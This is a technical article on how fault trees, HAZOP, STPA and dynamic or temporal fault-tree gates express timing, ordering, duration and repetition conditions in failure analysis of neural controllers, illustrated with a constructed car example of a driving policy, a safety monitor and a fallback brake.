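# Specifying temporal and ordering conditions in failure analysis of learned controllers

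## Failure analysis, learned controllers and conditions on time

Failure analysis is the branch of safety engineering that studies how a system can fail and, after an accident, why it did. It requires a statement of what the system ought to do. In their survey of safety validation, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call that statement the specification and count any violation of it as a failure. By this definition, a car that brakes one second too late has failed, even if all its parts work.

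Engineers have several methods for analyzing failures. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences up to the system. In a fault tree analysis, they start from one undesired event and work down to its causes. Fault tree analysis dates from 1961 and was first applied to a missile launch control system, according to *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025). Aerospace and nuclear engineers still rely on it.

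Timing matters in failure analysis when the same failures are harmless in one order and fatal in another, or when a correct response comes too late to help. An ordinary fault tree has no symbol for either case, and both can easily arise with a controller that acts ten times a second.

### How a fault tree works

The root of a fault tree is the top event, the undesired event at the level of the whole system. The leaves are the basic events, usually failures of single components, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs if all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The output of a voting gate occurs if at least k of its N inputs occur.

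Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, explain the method on a small system in Utrecht, where an underwater camera streams pictures of migrating fish in front of a canal lock. Members of the public can ring a virtual doorbell when they spot a fish, and the lock operator can watch the same pictures. The top event is that the lock fails to open:

lock fails = electricity fails OR (public fails AND operator fails)

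A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. The doorbell has five cut sets. One is {electricity fails, public fails}, which includes an unnecessary event because a power cut alone keeps the lock shut. A cut set is minimal if removing any event leaves a set that is no longer enough to cause the top event. The doorbell has two minimal cut sets, {electricity fails} and {public fails, operator fails}. Adding a failure to a cut set always gives another cut set, because the ordinary tree has no "not" gate, so a further failure cannot make a failed system work again.

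For larger trees, an algorithm finds the minimal cut sets. Jahanian's example is an industrial safety function with two ways of detecting a hazard and two valves to contain it. One detection path consists of sensors S1 and S2 and a logic solver L1, and the other of sensor S3 and a relay R1. The function fails if both paths fail or if both valves fail, and a path fails if any one of its devices fails. The algorithm starts with the top event in a table and replaces each gate by its inputs. An AND gate puts its inputs in the same row, while an OR gate splits the row into one row for each input. The top gate is an OR, so it gives two rows, "both paths fail" and "both valves fail". The first row then becomes six pairs, from {S1, S3} to {L1, R1}, each combining one of the three devices in the first path with one of the two in the second. Together with the pair of valves, these make seven minimal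 cut sets.

With Jahanian's failure data, the probability that both valves are out of service is about 4.3 in 100,000, compared with about 4.5 in 100,000 for the whole function, so better sensors would hardly change the total.

Ruijters and Stoelinga (2014), in *Fault Tree Analysis*, define the meaning of a fault tree as a function π(S, e), where S is the set of basic events that have failed and e is any event or gate in the tree. The function equals 1 if e fails and 0 if it does not. For an AND gate with inputs X and Y, it equals 1 exactly when both X and Y belong to S. Because S is a set, it does not record when or in what order the events failed, or whether any event failed more than once.

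### Learned controllers and their traces

A learned controller, or neural policy, is a trained neural network that maps observations to control actions in a feedback loop. The loop runs in fixed control steps, for example one every tenth of a second. In a self-driving car, the sensors deliver an observation at each step, such as a camera image and the current speed. The network uses it to compute an action, such as a steering angle, and the actuators carry out the action. The next observation depends on how the car and other road users have moved. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's outputs affect its later inputs. An error in one step therefore changes the situation the network faces in the next, and a small error can grow or vanish without any further fault.

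A trace is the time-stamped record of states, observations and actions in one run of this loop. The state is the true situation, such as a pedestrian's position, and the observation is the sensor data about it. A simulator can log both. On a public road the state is mostly unknown, so an analyst has to reconstruct it from the observations.

Identifying events in a trace requires yes-or-no statements about it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, use a standard labelling function, which labels each state with the statements that are true in it. Their example is a robot in an office building, with labels for the room it is in and a label for "the conference room is busy". The sequence of labels is enough to check whether the robot ever entered the conference room during a meeting. For a car, the labels might be "the car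 is in its lane" or "the command is unsafe". An event starts at the step where its label becomes true and lasts as long as the label stays true.

Engineers who test learned controllers already look for failures in whole sequences. In Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an adversary tries to make the system fail by disturbing its simulated environment with sensor noise, bad weather or the behaviour of other road users. The adversary searches for a sequence of disturbances because the system operates over time and a single disturbance may do nothing.

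### Four kinds of condition on time

Software engineers have collected the common forms of requirements on sequences. *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time* (2022) builds on catalogues that cover the order and occurrence of events, time bounds and probabilities. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, Konrad and Cheng extended an earlier set to quantitative time by adding patterns for duration, periodic events and order in real time. Four kinds of condition matter most for the failures of a controller.

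An order condition has the form "X occurs before Y". Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a component with a spare and a switch that activates the spare when the component fails. If the switch breaks before the component does, the spare is never activated and the system fails. If the switch breaks after activating the spare, its failure has no effect.

A delay condition has the form "Y occurs more than d seconds after X". Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign, using a neural network to detect the sign in camera images. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, the brakes slow the aircraft by at most 6 metres per second each second, and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. A rough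 calculation from these figures gives 46 metres travelled during the reaction and 20 during braking. The aircraft crosses the remaining 19 metres in 1.2 seconds, so an alert that comes 2 seconds after the sign is in range is a failure even if it is accurate.

A duration condition has the form "X lasts longer than d seconds". A command to steer towards the kerb barely moves a car if it lasts for one 0.1-second control step, but it can take the car out of its lane if it lasts for a second.

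A repetition condition has the form "at least k errors occur in n steps". The detector in Pai's system examines twelve images in a row, and the software confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of them, in any order. The pilot therefore gets no warning if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. Pai requires that the network miss a sign in at most one image in ten. At that rate, if misses are independent, as Pai assumes, seven or more misses in twelve images happen about 5 times in 100,000, well below the allowed 2 in 10,000.

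An AND gate can express none of these conditions, and the reason is the same each time. The gate's output depends only on the set of events that have occurred, so two traces with the same set always get the same output. For each condition there are two traces that contain the same events and differ in outcome:

| Condition | Harmless trace | Failure | Set of events in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: X before Y | Y, then X | X, then Y | {X, Y} |
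| Delay: Y more than 0.5 s after X | Y 0.3 s after X | Y 0.9 s after X | {X, Y} |
| Duration: X longer than 0.5 s | X for 0.1 s | X for 1 s | {X} |
| Repetition: X in at least 3 of 5 steps | X in 1 step | X in 3 steps | {X} |

Analysts can partly work around this. Pai treats the rule for confirming a sign as a voting gate, which is sound because there are only twelve images and each can have its own basic event. The same construction needs 36,000 basic events for a car that drives for an hour at ten steps a second. Analysts can also write "the brake engages more than 0.5 seconds after the command" in the box of one basic event. The tree is then correct, but no algorithm for cut sets can use the timing because it appears only in the box's text.

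The usual calculation of how often a cut set occurs finds a frequency for each order of failure, then loses the distinction by adding them. For a cut set {X, Y}, Jahanian multiplies the frequency of Y by the probability that X has already failed, does the same with X and Y exchanged, and adds the two products. The first product covers X failing before Y, and the second covers the reverse. If only "X before Y" is dangerous, the sum is too high because it also counts the harmless order.

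Other notations include time in the model. Dynamic fault trees have extra gates for it, including the priority-AND gate. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) explains that this gate triggers when its inputs occur in a predefined order. Temporal logic has operators such as "always" and "until" for statements about whole traces.

### The running example: a policy, a monitor and a brake

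The following example is constructed. It describes no real car, and its numbers serve only to make the conditions concrete. A neural policy drives a car in control steps of 0.1 seconds. A monitor checks the policy's commands, and when it detects an unsafe one it triggers a fallback brake, which stops the car. Three letters stand for three events:

- M: the monitor has lost the ability to trigger the fallback.
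- P: the policy issues an unsafe command, that is, a control action that leads to a hazard.
- B: the fallback brake is engaged.

M and P are failures. B is the response that ought to follow P, and what can go wrong with it is that it comes late or never. The top event is a crash, and there are two ways to get there. If M occurs before P, nothing stops the car. If the monitor works but B comes more than 0.5 seconds after P, the car crashes as well. Three runs show what a fault tree with a single AND gate over M and P makes of this:

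| Run | M | P | B | Outcome | M AND P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at 2.0 s | at 5.0 s | never | crash | 1 |
| 2 | at 9.0 s | at 5.0 s | at 5.3 s | car stops safely | 1 |
| 3 | never | at 5.0 s | at 5.9 s | crash | 0 |

The gate gives the correct result only for run 1. In run 2, the monitor breaks down almost four seconds after the brake has engaged, when the car no longer needs it, but the gate still outputs a failure. In run 3, the car crashes although no component has broken, and the gate outputs no failure. Adding "B is late" as another basic event under an OR gate corrects the result for run 3 but not for run 2, and it hides the 0.5 seconds in a label. An analyst who specifies only the order condition will also miss the crash that occurs if the monitor breaks down just after the unsafe command and before it has triggered the brake, because M does not precede P, yet B never comes.

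Neural policies add difficulties beyond notation, which would be the only problem if valves took the policy's place. Many of these policies output a probability for each possible action and draw one at random, so two runs from the same starting point can contain different events, or the same events in a different order. They can also make errors when no part is broken. As Pai points out, a trained network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, whether right or wrong, and a detector that misses a sign is working as its developers built it. Pai therefore enters the miss in the fault tree as insufficient performance, where conventional practice would enter a random hardware failure. There is nothing to repair before the next image, which the network may well get right. The requirements are also often incomplete. Developers tend to convey what they want through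 a reward function or demonstrations, and Manganaris and colleagues warn that policies trained this way can end up unsafe or misaligned. For the car, this affects the definition of event P, because someone has to decide which commands count as unsafe before anyone can say when P occurred.

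## Finding timing and ordering hazards with guide words and unsafe control actions

Before anyone can write "B within 0.5 seconds of P" in a formal notation, someone has to notice that braking late is dangerous. Safety engineers usually look for such hazards in a group, working from a description of the system and applying a fixed list of prompts to each part. HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, and STPA, which treats accidents as failures of control, are two such methods with prompts about time.

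### Guide words for clock time and for sequence

In a HAZOP (hazard and operability) study, a team combines a system parameter, such as temperature or flow, with a guide word, such as "more" or "reverse", to describe a deviation from what the designers intended. "More" temperature means overheating, and "reverse" flow means the product runs backwards. The team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards, and records them in a table. Process engineers have worked this way since the 1970s.

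Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, gives a list of eleven guide words adapted from the international HAZOP standard. Four of them concern time:

- **Early** and **late**: something happens earlier or later than expected by the clock.
- **Before** and **after**: something happens before or after its expected place in a sequence.

An action can be late and still be in the right order. Suppose the monitor in the running example has to check each command before the car carries it out. If the check takes 0.9 seconds and the car waits for the result, the check is late but in order. If the car does not wait, even a fast check can come after the wheels have turned. Starting the check early is harmful only if it happens before the policy issues its new command, because the monitor then approves the old one.

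Guiochet applied the method to a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, walk and sit down. He describes each task by the conditions that must hold before, during and after it, and combines every condition with six guide words. Standing up has nine conditions, which gives 54 possible deviations. One condition is that the robot is in front of the patient. Under the guide word "no", the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall. Under "late", the robot would check its position only when the patient is already rising. The six guide words include "early" and "late" but not "before" and "after", so an analyst who uses only this list is not prompted to consider events that happen in the wrong order.

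### STPA step by step

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) grew out of an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. In that model, safety depends on how people, software and machines interact, so an accident can happen when every component works as designed. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe four steps, and Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, count the writing of safety requirements as a fifth:

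1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. For the car, one loss is an injury, and one hazard is that the car keeps moving under an unsafe command.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of controllers and the processes they control. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. In the car, the policy steers, and the monitor reads the policy's commands and can engage the fallback brake.
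3. They go through the control actions and ask how each could lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. They look for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could bring about an unsafe control action. Typical ones are missing feedback and a controller with a wrong picture of the process it controls.
5. They write requirements that prevent these scenarios or limit the harm.

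Step 3 uses four types of unsafe control action: the controller does not provide the action; it provides the action in the wrong situation; it provides the action too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it stops the action too soon or continues it too long. The last type applies only to continuous actions such as braking. A complete entry names the controller, the type, the control action, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because braking that saves a pedestrian in one situation can cause a rear-end collision in another.

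The table below applies the types to one of the monitor's control actions, engaging the fallback brake. The entries are hypothetical, like the rest of the example. STPA puts timing and order in one type, but they have separate rows here because they are different conditions.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The monitor does not engage the brake after the policy has issued an unsafe command. | The car stops by itself if the monitor no longer sends a regular signal that it is working. |
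| Provided | The monitor engages the brake when the command is safe and another car is close behind. | The rate of false alarms stays below an agreed limit. |
| Wrong timing | The monitor engages the brake more than 0.5 s after an unsafe command. | The brake engages within five control steps of the command. |
| Wrong order | The monitor engages the brake before it has cut off the policy, which is still commanding the car to accelerate. | The monitor cuts off the policy first. |
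| Wrong duration | The monitor releases the brake while the car is still moving. | The brake stays engaged until the car has stopped. |

Event M, the monitor's breakdown, is not a control action, so it does not appear among the unsafe control actions. It belongs in step 4, as one reason why the brake does not engage. Unlike the condition "M before P", the "not provided" row covers crashes in which the monitor breaks down just after the unsafe command, as well as those in which it breaks down before. But the order of M and P now appears only in the wording of a loss scenario. In STPA, the check on order applies to control actions, so an analyst can complete the whole table without considering whether the monitor failed first.

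### Timing hazards in a neural flight controller

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a system much like the car. In the planned flight test it covers, a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The network's commands pass through a run-time assurance system, a filter that lets safe commands through and replaces an unsafe one with the closest safe command. A separate envelope monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board if the aircraft exceeds certain limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe their work as the first STPA of a neural controller bounded by run-time assurance.

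They found timing hazards on almost every link between these parts:

| Mistimed action | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends a command too early or too late. | The network is out of step with the filter and the airframe. | All of them use the same clock. |
| The filter sends a command too late. | The computation takes longer than the control cycle. | The filter finds a solution within part of the cycle. |
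| The lead aircraft sends a position report when some values are out of date. | Its sensors update position and velocity at different rates. | The lead aircraft samples all values at the same time step. |
| The lead aircraft reports its position too late and the wingman is on a collision course. | One of the sensor updates misses its cycle. | The wingman tolerates small delays. |
| The safety pilot takes over too late. | The pilot is distracted or has lost sight of the lead aircraft. | The pilot ends the test in such a case. |
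| The envelope monitor hands over too early. | The aircraft is close to a limit and the measurements are noisy. | Training teaches the network to stay within the limits despite noise. |

The requirement for a shared clock recurs on four links and is easy to check. Several other requirements are harder to check because "small delays" and "part of the cycle" have no numbers. Hobbs and colleagues present the requirements as work in progress and leave the required frequencies and the tolerance for delay to the design phase, so an engineer could not yet test the wingman against the fourth row.

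The analysis has no entries for wrong order, since its timing type covers only "too early" and "too late". It does include a case where duration matters, because flying quickly through the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft may be harmless but staying there can cause a loss of control. The filter has no model of this turbulence, so the requirement makes the safety pilot responsible for watching it.

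### Other studies of learned components

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to find its dock. It applies guide words to the whole system, to the development of the network and to the network's internal layers. For the two machine-learning levels, it adds the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable", none of which is about time. It lists "early" and "late" among the common guide words, but the selected results it prints include no early or late deviations.

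Their tables list time as a cause. Lagging or conflicting information can lead to a wrong data value, and the vehicle should then keep the maximum safe distance while it is uncertain. A hardware mismatch can leave the vehicle without an estimate of its position. The remedy is to synchronise data and results to a common time, much as the flight test did with its shared clock.

The 2023 survey by Qi, Dong and colleagues covers 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. Only two analyse the development process as well as the system in operation. The survey's extended method, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for development and for the layers inside the network. Its case study is an emergency brake controlled by a policy trained through reinforcement learning. Although emergency brakes exist because drivers sometimes react too slowly, none of the five unsafe control actions in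 the paper concerns a late response. They include an incomplete reward function, a wrong training setting and a failure to provide the correct action signal. The resulting requirements are about training, for example more varied training data. The paper gives only examples, so the full analysis may include late braking, but the extra detail about the network did not make it prominent.

Later work extends STPA to machine-learning systems outside vehicles. Rismani and colleagues analysed a warning system for sepsis in preterm infants, an automatic insulin pump and image generators for storyboards, and turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE. In the insulin case, one unsafe control action is that the pump fails to release the required amount at a given time. The guideline also gives an example of wrong order in preparing training data for an algorithm that predicts reoffending.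 A filter removes outliers before anyone has dealt with the missing values, which produces a low-quality dataset. The guideline's table has no column for order, so this example appears under "too late or too early". The guideline mentions wrong order in its definition of that type of unsafe control action, but not in the questions that analysts have to answer. Developing requirements is also outside its scope, so it derives none from either hazard.

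Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, use a checklist that treats timing and ordering separately. It covers whether a control action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early. They apply it to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model to propose answers for people to review. In the control action they examine, data scientists change the chatbot's model or instructions. Upgrading too early, without thorough analysis, can destabilise the service, and delaying a change can leave users with poor performance. The review also showed that nobody was required to check the monitoring dashboard regularly. They therefore call for automated alerts, a process for eliminating false alarms, and a person responsible for monthly check-ins with the operator.

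### The reference time for "too late"

To record an action as late, an analyst needs to know when it was due. The fallback brake is due 0.5 seconds after the unsafe command, but the policy usually has no such deadline. Its developers may have trained it with a reward for driving well and a penalty for crashing, neither of which specifies when the car should start to brake for a pedestrian. If the policy brakes at 6.0 seconds and the car hits someone, one analyst can argue that braking was due at 5.0 seconds and another at 5.5, and no document specifies which is correct.

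A shared clock does not help with this. It ensures that the network delivers each command on time, but the first command to brake can still come too late. Hobbs and colleagues record the network's bad decisions under "provided", as commands that would bring the aircraft too close to another, and penalize them during training. The car's late braking could fit three types. The policy did not provide braking from 5.0 to 6.0 seconds, it provided ten commands to keep going during that time, and it then provided braking too late. Any of these entries records the hazard, but only the last needs a reference time and leads to a deadline that engineers can test.

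One reply is that timing can be defined relative to the process being controlled. Guiochet's definition of "late" for the robotic walker refers to synchronisation with the environment, so it does not depend on how the controller works internally. The calculation for Pai's taxiing aircraft also works for the car, with the pilot's reaction time left out. If the car has equally strong brakes and is travelling at 15 metres per second towards a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead, any policy, however it was trained, must begin braking within 0.75 seconds unless the car can steer around the pedestrian.

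Hobbs and colleagues generalize this calculation in their flight-test analysis by defining a safe set, the states from which some permitted control can still keep the aircraft within all its safety constraints from then on. A state x belongs to the set if hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every constraint i. A wingman that is still at the minimum distance but closing in too fast to avoid a collision has not yet broken a distance limit, but it is already outside the safe set. An action is therefore too late if it begins after the aircraft has left the set. Their tables use a different criterion for "too early", which applies when the safety pilot or the envelope monitor takes over while the automatic system is still safe, so that the test is lost.

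This works only if the analysts have a good model of the motion and know where the other aircraft or the pedestrian is. It also gives the last possible moment, which may be much later than a careful driver would brake.

Outside vehicles, the reference time often comes from the people around the system. Rismani and colleagues found that in their AI cases the judgement "too early or too late" often depended more on sociotechnical context (how people and organisations use the system) than on technical timing. Their guideline tells analysts to ask whether an action comes too early or too late "in a given timeline", so they have to state which timeline they mean. The sepsis warning is supposed to come before clinicians suspect an infection themselves, so its deadline depends on how quickly they would have noticed. For the chatbot, an upgrade is "premature" if it comes before the data scientists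 have assessed the new version, so the timing problem is really about the order of two events.

The finding supports the reply, but the evidence is limited to three case studies that one lead author analysed and co-authors reviewed. The paper does not report how many timing entries depended on context. A deadline taken from context also holds only in that context. For example, a hospital with more ward staff may notice an infection sooner and so need an earlier warning from the same algorithm.

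For the driving policy, analysts can use stopping distance to calculate when braking for a stationary pedestrian becomes too late, and write that deadline as a temporal logic formula. Stopping distance does not determine when the car should signal a turn or let another driver merge, so someone has to decide what counts as late in those cases. Until they do, the requirement is only partly defined.

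## Order of failures in fault trees

An order condition such as "M before P" needs no deadline. An analyst only has to know that the monitor failed before the policy issued its unsafe command, not how long before. Dynamic and temporal fault trees add gates for such conditions to the ordinary AND and OR gates. According to Edifor's *Quantitative Analysis of Dynamic Safety-Critical Systems Using Temporal Fault Trees* (2014), Fussell and colleagues analysed one of the oldest, the priority-AND gate, in 1976. In the early 1990s, Dugan and colleagues combined it with gates for spare parts, triggered failures and enforced sequences to form what became known as the dynamic fault tree. Temporal fault trees, which came later, focus on the logic of order, so that an analyst can simplify a tree of ordered events much as they would simplify an ordinary tree with Boolean algebra.

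### The gates

A priority-AND gate (PAND) fails if all its inputs fail in order from left to right. *One Net Fits All* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2018) uses one to model a computer with a switch that connects a backup power supply when the mains fails. The switch is the left input and the mains is the right, because a broken switch matters only if it breaks before the mains fails. If the mains fails first, the gate can no longer fail, and Junges and colleagues call it fail-safe.

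A priority-OR (POR) gate fails if its leftmost input fails before any of the others, even if the others never fail. It suits systems in which one failure can protect against the effects of another. Ruijters and Stoelinga mention a plant that can explode if its safety valve is broken and its pump is working, but not if the pump is broken. A POR gate with the valve on the left and the pump on the right fails only if the valve breaks while the pump is still running. In an ordinary fault tree, a further failure can never make the system safer, so the analyst would have to treat every broken valve as dangerous.

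A simultaneous-AND gate (SAND) fails if all its inputs fail at the same moment.

A functional dependency (FDEP) represents a common cause by connecting a trigger to one or more dependent events, which fail as soon as the trigger does. Edifor's example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which damaged cables for power, control and instruments almost at once. In the car, a fault in a computer that runs both the policy and the monitor could trigger P and M together. Some versions include a probability that the trigger causes the dependent event to fail, for example 80 per cent.

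A spare gate has a main part and one or more spares. When the part in use fails, the gate switches to the next spare that still works and is not taken by another gate. The gate fails when no such spare is left. For example, the two wheels of a motorbike can share one spare, but the second puncture stops the bike. A cold spare cannot fail until it is in use, a warm spare fails at a lower rate in reserve than in use, and a hot spare fails at the same rate in both.

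A sequence enforcer (SEQ) looks similar to a PAND gate in a diagram but has a different meaning. A PAND gate lets its inputs fail in any order and detects whether they failed in the stated one, whereas a sequence enforcer allows only the stated order, so its second event cannot happen until the first has. With M on the left and P on the right, a PAND gate allows the policy to issue an unsafe command while the monitor works, and treats that run as harmless. A sequence enforcer over the same events would mean that the policy never issues an unsafe command while the monitor works. This is false of the car, and no one would notice the mistake from the list of events alone.

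### Failure times and cut sequences

The function π(S, e), which defines an ordinary fault tree, takes a set of failed events, so it cannot represent the order in which they failed. *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of Dynamic Fault Trees in HOL4* (Elderhalli, Ahmad and colleagues, 2018) replaces the set with times. Each event has one failure time, which is infinite if the event never happens, and each gate computes its own failure time from those of its inputs. HOL4 is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In the table, x and y are the failure times of X and Y.

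| Gate | Failure time of the output |
|---|---|
| X AND Y | max(x, y) |
| X OR Y | min(x, y) |
| X PAND Y | y if x ≤ y, otherwise infinite |
| X POR Y | x if x < y, otherwise infinite |
| X SAND Y | x if x = y, otherwise infinite |
| Y depends on trigger X | min(x, y), as the new failure time of Y |
| X is the main part, Y a cold spare | y if x < y, otherwise infinite |

Elderhalli and colleagues define POR and SAND as operators called "Before" and "Simultaneous", and prove that a hot spare gives the same result as an AND gate.

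A PAND gate with M on the left fails at 5.0 seconds in the car's run 1 and, unlike the AND gate, correctly never fails in run 2. It still misses the crash in run 3, because M never happens. Specifying late responses requires a notation that can express delays.

Each event has only one failure time, so every event is latched. In the car example, P must therefore mean the first unsafe command in the whole analysis. The policy can issue unsafe commands repeatedly, but the gate does not account for any after the first.

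In a tree with order gates, minimal cut sequences replace the minimal cut sets of a static tree. A minimal cut sequence is an ordered list of basic events that is enough to cause the top event and from which no event can be dropped. Suppose the car has two monitors and either can trigger the brake. The car then crashes if both break down before the unsafe command, which gives the tree (M1 AND M2) PAND P. Its output is finite exactly when max(m1, m2) ≤ p, so the minimal cut sequences are (M1, M2, P) and (M2, M1, P). The cut set {M1, M2, P} covers all six orders of these events, four of which are harmless.

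In 2004, Tang and Dugan proposed an algorithm for finding such sequences. As Edifor describes it, the algorithm replaces every dynamic gate with its static counterpart, finds the minimal cut sets, and then puts the order conditions back. Edifor objects that the algorithm ignores order in the second step, where it decides what is redundant, so the final list can contain superfluous or contradictory sequences. For example, if a tree requires both "X strictly before Y" and "Y strictly before X", its static version has the cut set {X, Y}, although no run can satisfy both conditions.

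The temporal methods avoid this by giving order its own algebraic laws. Elderhalli and colleagues verified more than 80 such theorems with HOL4, including that "X before (Y or Z)" equals "X before Y, and X before Z". This law holds because X precedes the earlier of Y and Z exactly when it precedes both. Schilling's *Contribution to Temporal Fault Tree Analysis* (2015), an English translation of a thesis examined in 2009, adds operators for priority-AND (PAND) and SAND to the Boolean "and", "or" and "not". His rules turn a formula into a list of alternative event sequences and then remove those that are not minimal. Pandora has gates for PAND, POR and SAND and its own set of laws.

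*Dynamic Model-based Safety Analysis* (Mahmud, 2012) uses Pandora to derive temporal fault trees from state machines, which are diagrams of a system's states and the events that cause transitions between them. Mahmud argues that lists of sequences are most valuable when there are no failure data, as in early design. This argument applies well to a neural policy, whose developers may have no credible rate for unsafe commands. They can still learn from a cut sequence that the monitor's failure is dangerous only if it comes before the unsafe command, and decide to test the monitor before every journey.

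### The probability that the monitor fails first

With failure rates, an analyst can calculate how much the order matters. Suppose the monitor breaks down at a constant rate of 0.0001 per hour, the policy issues its first unsafe command at a constant rate of 0.001 per hour, and the two are independent. The question is how likely a crash is within 1,000 hours of driving. For an AND gate, the probability is the product of the two separate probabilities:

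(1 − e^−0.1) × (1 − e^−1) = 0.0952 × 0.6321 = 0.060

For a PAND gate, Elderhalli and colleagues prove a formula that applies to any two independent basic events with continuous failure times. If F_M(p) is the probability that the monitor has broken down by time p, and f_P(p) is the probability density of the first unsafe command at time p, then

Pr(M before P, both within t) = ∫₀ᵗ f_P(p) F_M(p) dp

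The integral goes through every moment at which the unsafe command might come and weighs it by the probability that the monitor has already gone. With the rates above, it becomes

∫₀¹⁰⁰⁰ 0.001 e^(−0.001p) (1 − e^(−0.0001p)) dp = 0.6321 − (0.001/0.0011)(1 − e^−1.1) = 0.6321 − 0.6065 = 0.026

The static tree overstates the probability by a factor of 2.3. The difference, about 0.035, is the probability of runs like run 2, in which both events happen but the unsafe command comes while the monitor still works.

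Choosing the wrong order gate also changes the result:

| Model of M and P | What it counts | Probability in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AND | M and P, in any order | 0.060 |
| PAND | M, then P | 0.026 |
| POR | M before P, even if P never comes | 0.061 |
| AND with a sequence enforcer | M, then P, where P is impossible until M has happened | 0.036 |

The POR gate adds another 0.035 for journeys in which the monitor breaks down and no unsafe command follows within the 1,000 hours. These journeys are worth knowing about because the car is unprotected, although nobody has been hurt. The sequence enforcer gives a higher figure than the PAND gate because it prevents P from occurring first, so the monitor has time to break down before P in runs where P would otherwise have come first.

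Over short periods, the ratio between the AND and PAND probabilities hardly depends on the failure rates. If two events both happen within a single hour, the two orders are almost equally likely, so the AND gate overstates the probability of one particular order by a factor of about two. With three inputs the factor is about six, and with n inputs it is about n!. Such an overestimate is safe, but Schilling, who wrote his thesis while working in functional safety at BMW, warns that imprecise trees can lead engineers to designs that are more complex and costly than the system needs.

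Constant rates are assumed for convenience, since the formula works for any continuous distribution. Independence is harder to justify for a car, because heavy fog can both mislead the policy and blind the monitor, and the two events then tend to occur close together or even simultaneously.

### Simultaneous failures

Fussell's definition, as Edifor quotes it, requires the inputs of a PAND gate to occur "in a specific order", but does not specify what happens if two of them occur together. Later accounts differ on this. A strict (or exclusive) PAND gate requires x to occur before y (x < y), so it does not fail if they occur together, while an inclusive one also fails in that case (x ≤ y).

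| Account | Treatment of ties | How the analyst gets results |
|---|---|---|
| Dugan's dynamic fault trees | Open in the original wording of PAND | Mostly Markov chains |
| Pandora, as Edifor quantifies it | Strict PAND, with SAND for ties | Cut sequences, then formulas or simulation |
| Schilling | A separate SAND operator | Cut sequences, then formulas |
| Elderhalli and colleagues | Inclusive PAND, with a separate operator for ties | Formulas proved in HOL4 |
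| Junges and colleagues | Strict and inclusive versions of PAND and POR | Petri nets, which give Markov models |

For many hardware systems, strict and inclusive gates have the same probability. If two parts fail independently at times drawn from continuous distributions, the probability that they fail at the same moment is zero. Elderhalli and colleagues therefore treat the simultaneous failure of two such basic events as an event that never happens.

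In the trace of a learned controller, however, two events in the same control step have the same time stamp, so ties can occur. Ties are still very rare if M and P are independent. With the rates above, the chance that both first occur in the same step is less than two in a billion over 1,000 hours.

Common causes make ties much more likely. Suppose one in ten of the monitor's breakdowns comes from an overheating computer that also makes the policy issue an unsafe command in the same step, and the overall rates of M and P are unchanged. A strict PAND gate then gives a crash probability of about 0.023, and an inclusive one gives about 0.029. The inclusive gate is right for the car, because a monitor that fails in the same step as the command cannot trigger the brake. The strict POR gate is right for the valve and the pump, because there is no explosion if the pump stops at the same moment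 the valve breaks.

Edifor adds a parameterised SAND gate to Pandora for nearly simultaneous failures, meaning those within a chosen interval d of each other. Setting d to 0.1 seconds does not reproduce the time steps exactly, because two events 0.02 seconds apart count as simultaneous for this gate but can have different time stamps in the trace if a boundary between steps falls between them.

Even after an analyst has chosen a strict or an inclusive gate, the result can depend on how failures propagate through the tree. Junges and colleagues studied this by translating dynamic fault trees into Petri nets, which are diagrams in which tokens move between places. In their translation, a token in a place means that the corresponding event has failed, and priorities determine which of several possible moves happens first. By changing only the priorities and the treatment of conflicts between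 moves, they reproduced four existing interpretations of dynamic fault trees and defined a new one.

One of their examples fits the car if an unsafe command can crash the monitor's software. P is then the trigger of a functional dependency and M the dependent event, and both are inputs of an inclusive PAND gate with M on the left. When P happens, there are two possibilities. If the dependency acts first, M and P count as simultaneous and the gate fails. If the gate reacts first, P has come before M and the gate is fail-safe. The five meanings give four different results:

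- In the one that belongs to the tool Galileo, and in the new one, the dependency acts first, so the car crashes.
- In the one that belongs to the model checker Storm, the gate reacts first, so it does not.
- In the one that belongs to the tool DFTCalc, either can come first and the model leaves the choice open.
- In an older translation into Petri nets, the choice is random, with equal probabilities.

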